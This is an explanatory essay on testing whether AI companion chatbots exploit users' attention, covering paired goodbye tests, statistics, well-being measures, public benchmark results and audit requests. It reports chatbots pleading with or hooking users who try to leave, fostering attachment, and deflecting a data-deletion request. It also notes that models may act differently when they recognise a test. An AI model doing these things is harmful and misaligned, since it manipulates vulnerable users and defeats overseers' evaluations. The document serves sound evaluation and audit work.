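How a tester changes the attention signal depends on the product. If the software turns eye-tracking data into a line of text for the model, the tester can edit that line. If the product uses a camera, the tester can show it a recording of someone looking at the screen, then one of someone looking away. If the product detects idleness, the tester can record what the app sends during ten minutes of no activity and during ten minutes in which someone scrolls through the chat, then compare the two.

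### When the signal is a message

Adding a goodbye also changes the rest of the conversation, so the best available test uses a pair of messages that differ as little as possible. One user writes, "That was fun. I have to go to the dentist now." The other writes "tomorrow" instead of "now". The two messages match in length, tone and topic, but only the first is an exit signal.

Even this pair isn't perfectly fair, because the two messages call for different replies. A friendly chatbot might ask whether the user is nervous about tomorrow's appointment, but the same question would delay someone who has to leave now. The judges should also record plain facts about each reply, such as whether it asks a question or raises a new topic. A considerate companion should ask fewer questions after a goodbye, so even an equal rate in both copies would be a bad sign. The tester should also check replies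 to goodbyes against a fixed rule about what a farewell may contain.

The tester needs many pairs with different reasons for leaving, because any one reason, like a dentist's appointment, may attract unusual sympathy. Blinding is also imperfect, because a reply such as "You're leaving already?" reveals which copy it came from. A precise list of moves leaves judges less room to let that knowledge affect their marks.

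### A gap of 27 points

In an invented example, re-engagement moves appear in 4% of the 1,000 attentive runs and 31% of the 1,000 leaving runs. The gap is 27 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the tester repeated the test, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 30 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

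The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 20 runs of one conversation tend to give similar results. A companion might plead in every run of a conversation about a breakup and in none about cooking. It is safer to calculate the gap for each of the 50 conversations and see how much the gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error of the average gap is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points. The gap is still clear, but a tester who wants more precision will gain more from writing new conversations than from rerunning the same ones.

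A small gap is much harder to detect. With 1,000 independent runs of each kind, a rise from 4% to 6% would be only about twice its standard error. Yet on an app that receives a million goodbyes a day, that rise would mean 20,000 more attempts a day to keep people from leaving. A small test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an app is harmless.

Judges' mistakes shrink the measured gap if they are equally common in both copies. For example, if judges catch 90% of re-engagement moves and wrongly flag 2% of other replies, the measured gap is 88% of the real one, so a measured gap of 27 points implies a real gap of about 31. Mistakes that are more common after goodbyes can create a gap where none exists.

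### What would show exploitation

A gap shows only that behavior depends on the signal. A tutor such as Guru should show one too.

A system could still exploit attention without showing a gap, since a model trained on engagement might use hooks in 31% of runs with attentive users and 31% of runs with users who are leaving. The tester should therefore report both rates as well as their difference.

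Researchers have to measure what happens to people to find out whether the behavior serves them. Four measures are especially useful together because each has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

| Measure | Evidence of help | Evidence of exploitation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Students remember more weeks later | Sessions get longer but people achieve no more | Someone chatting for company may have no definite goal |
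| Regret | The next day, people are glad they stayed | People wish they had left at their first goodbye | People who are attached to a companion may not admit regret |
| Time taken to leave | The extra time goes on something the user asked for | People have to say goodbye repeatedly | Some people enjoy long farewells |
| Use after switching the feature off | People do worse and ask for it back | Use falls and nobody does worse | People may move to another app |

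The last measure works best as a randomized trial. Suppose a company switches off a companion's reactions to fading attention for a random half of its users, and that group's average use falls from 40 minutes a day to 30. The fall alone doesn't show whether the feature was helping people or trapping them. If the people without it sleep better and feel less regret than the other half, the extra ten minutes were probably engagement extraction. If they feel lonelier and want the feature back, it was probably helping them.

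*Position* recommends asking volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks after they use a system, and testing whether repeated use increases regret or reliance. It suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with questions about the behavior under study. The latter are more likely to detect the effect of a single feature. For example, a system that pressures someone to stay when they say goodbye may keep them up half an hour later without changing how they rate their life as a whole. Researchers should also recruit people before the trial starts, because those who quit an app they dislike are unlikely to answer its survey.

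### What existing benchmarks measure

Several public benchmarks test related behavior, though none of the four described here runs a paired-signal test.

HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, includes respect for users' attention among its eight principles. It tests each model on 800 scenarios under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to follow the principles, and instructions to disregard them (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). In one example, a user asked GPT-4o to delete their personal information. The model replied that it used the data to make their conversations "unique and tailored just for you" and asked what was worrying them.

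By default, the models behaved acceptably on most criteria, but nearly all did poorly on respecting attention. When told to disregard people's well-being, most became actively harmful. The makers' event page, Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, puts the share at 71% of 14 models, while ForkLog reports 67% of 15. Both figures work out to ten models, so the makers apparently added one that held up. The four that held up in the larger set were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

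Building Humane Technology thinks the poor scores on attention suggest that companies train models to maximize engagement. That is possible, but a model trained only to seem helpful might also keep offering to do more. HumaneBench also tests only single exchanges, so it can't show how a model's behavior changes as a relationship develops. Erika Anderson, the organization's founder, writes in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that benchmarks "don't show actual human impact".

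*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. One kind, called user retention, covers replies that try to foster a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts designed to provoke it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. This category is less relevant to exploiting attention than its name suggests, and the scores don't show how a model reacts when someone wants to leave. All 14 models are also badly outdated now.

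### The newest scores

The newest scores on HumaneBench's criteria come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a larger project led by the MIT Media Lab. The project turned 26 benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no measures of behavior. Each measure has three situations, and each situation has a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on every version produced 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges. One language model played the user and tried to provoke a failure, and another judged the results.

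On the measures drawn from HumaneBench, the models showed desirable behavior in 64.4% of tests but avoided harmful behavior in 34.0%. On a measure from another benchmark, they avoided soliciting re-engagement in 1.7% of cases. Each measure covers six situations and ten models, so 1.7% is apparently one conversation out of 60.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that its scores don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use, so the 98% doesn't mean chatbots cling to their users that often. The simulated user was trying to make the model fail, and the measure counts any message that may invite further interaction, which could include a routine offer to help with the next step. Every model also failed every test on another set of harmful behaviors, which involve intruding on people's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues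 want to check the scoring of those tests before blaming the models, and the 1.7% deserves the same caution.

Outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations. A majority agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, but the experts considered the examples an adequate test of the measure in only 60.6% of assessments. They also asked for a clearer distinction between long, productive use and engagement that interferes with well-being, which suggests that the definition needs work and that adding more conversations won't be enough.

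The ten models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The results appeared only in October 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have newer flagship models, so the scores don't cover the most capable current models.

### A control group and two judges

The benchmark *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to a paired design. It tested whether chatbots encourage users who treat them as friends or partners. A language model played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. In the control conversations, the character stayed emotionally distant. In the others, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, became attached to it, depended on it, or did all three.

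The researchers collected 800 transcripts from eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to their main judge, six models encouraged attachment significantly more when the character did all three than in the control conversations. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight models now have successors.

The conversations differed in the user's attachment, not their attention. One of the seven scored behaviors includes distress at the end of a session, but it combines this with other unprompted emotion. The simulated user also had instructions to come back after saying good night, as if hours or days had passed. The scores therefore can't show whether a model lets users leave.

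The benchmark's most useful lesson for a paired-signal test is that results can depend on the choice of judge. Two language models scored every reply from 0 to 3 and ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. But the main judge gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, while the other gave a 0 to only 8.9%. The worst chatbot encouraged attachment 7.1 times as much as the best by the main judge's scores, but 2.4 times as much by the other's. The judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons with the control group.

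A judge that rarely gives a perfect score rates the control conversations lower, which leaves less room for the conversations with a signal to score worse. Two judges can therefore agree about which chatbot is worst but disagree about whether a signal changed its behavior. In this case, the main judge was the model that also played the user, and Anthropic made both that model and the two chatbots that did best. The second judge, from OpenAI, also ranked those two best, so favoritism is a less likely explanation.

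Judges also need context. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), four AI judges read the same 200 replies from conversations about suicidal thoughts. Depending on the judge, 52.7% to 61.0% of the replies were found to contain an offer to continue talking. Such an offer may be the kindest response to someone who has just refused other help, so a tester shouldn't automatically count it as exploitation. People should label a random sample of the replies, and the tester should use their labels to correct the automated judge.

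All four benchmarks rely on text, and none supplies gaze data or idle time. They also don't compare the same conversation with and without a goodbye. The audit of farewells in six companion apps tested real goodbyes in real products, but it had no conversations with attentive users for comparison. Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by proposing matched versions of a situation, one with an attentive user and one with a user who is leaving, to ImpactBench, which already runs each situation in matched teenage and adult versions and accepts new measures from outsiders.

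### What an auditor should ask for

Outsiders often test a model through a developer's programming interface, which leaves out the hidden instructions, memory and notifications in the finished app that people use. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the hidden instructions in commercial chatbots, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that such additions can substantially change a conversation. Testing the app itself solves this problem but doesn't show why the app behaves as it does.

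Company records can. An auditor, meaning an independent examiner with access to them, should ask for at least the following:

| Records | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Everything the model receives, including hidden instructions and sensor summaries | Whether attention signals reach it |
| The definition of each reward, with the replies that score highest | Whether training favors replies that keep people talking |
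| Product experiments on goodbyes, notifications and session length | What the company knew about the effects, and which measures it used to decide |
| Notification records, with the rule that triggered each message | Whether the app targets people who have gone quiet |
| The reasons for releasing one version over another | Whether engagement influenced the choice after training |

The experiments are especially valuable because they can separate cause from correlation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* couldn't determine from its logs whether romantic messages prolong conversations, but a company can find out by randomly giving some users a less romantic companion. The auditor should ask for a complete list of experiments, including abandoned ones, since a company could otherwise hand over only those that make it look good.

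These records contain people's most private conversations, but an auditor rarely needs to read them. The auditor can write the analysis, have the company run it, and receive only the totals. To check that the company ran it honestly, the auditor can create test accounts beforehand, use them in a known way, and see whether the totals include that activity.

The company shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor until the test is over, because it could switch off the hooks for those accounts. Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule this out. A test that replays real conversations, with the users' permission, would be harder to spot than one that uses an invented script. The auditor also has to repeat the test after major updates, since a new model or a changed instruction can bring back a behavior that the last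 audit didn't find.
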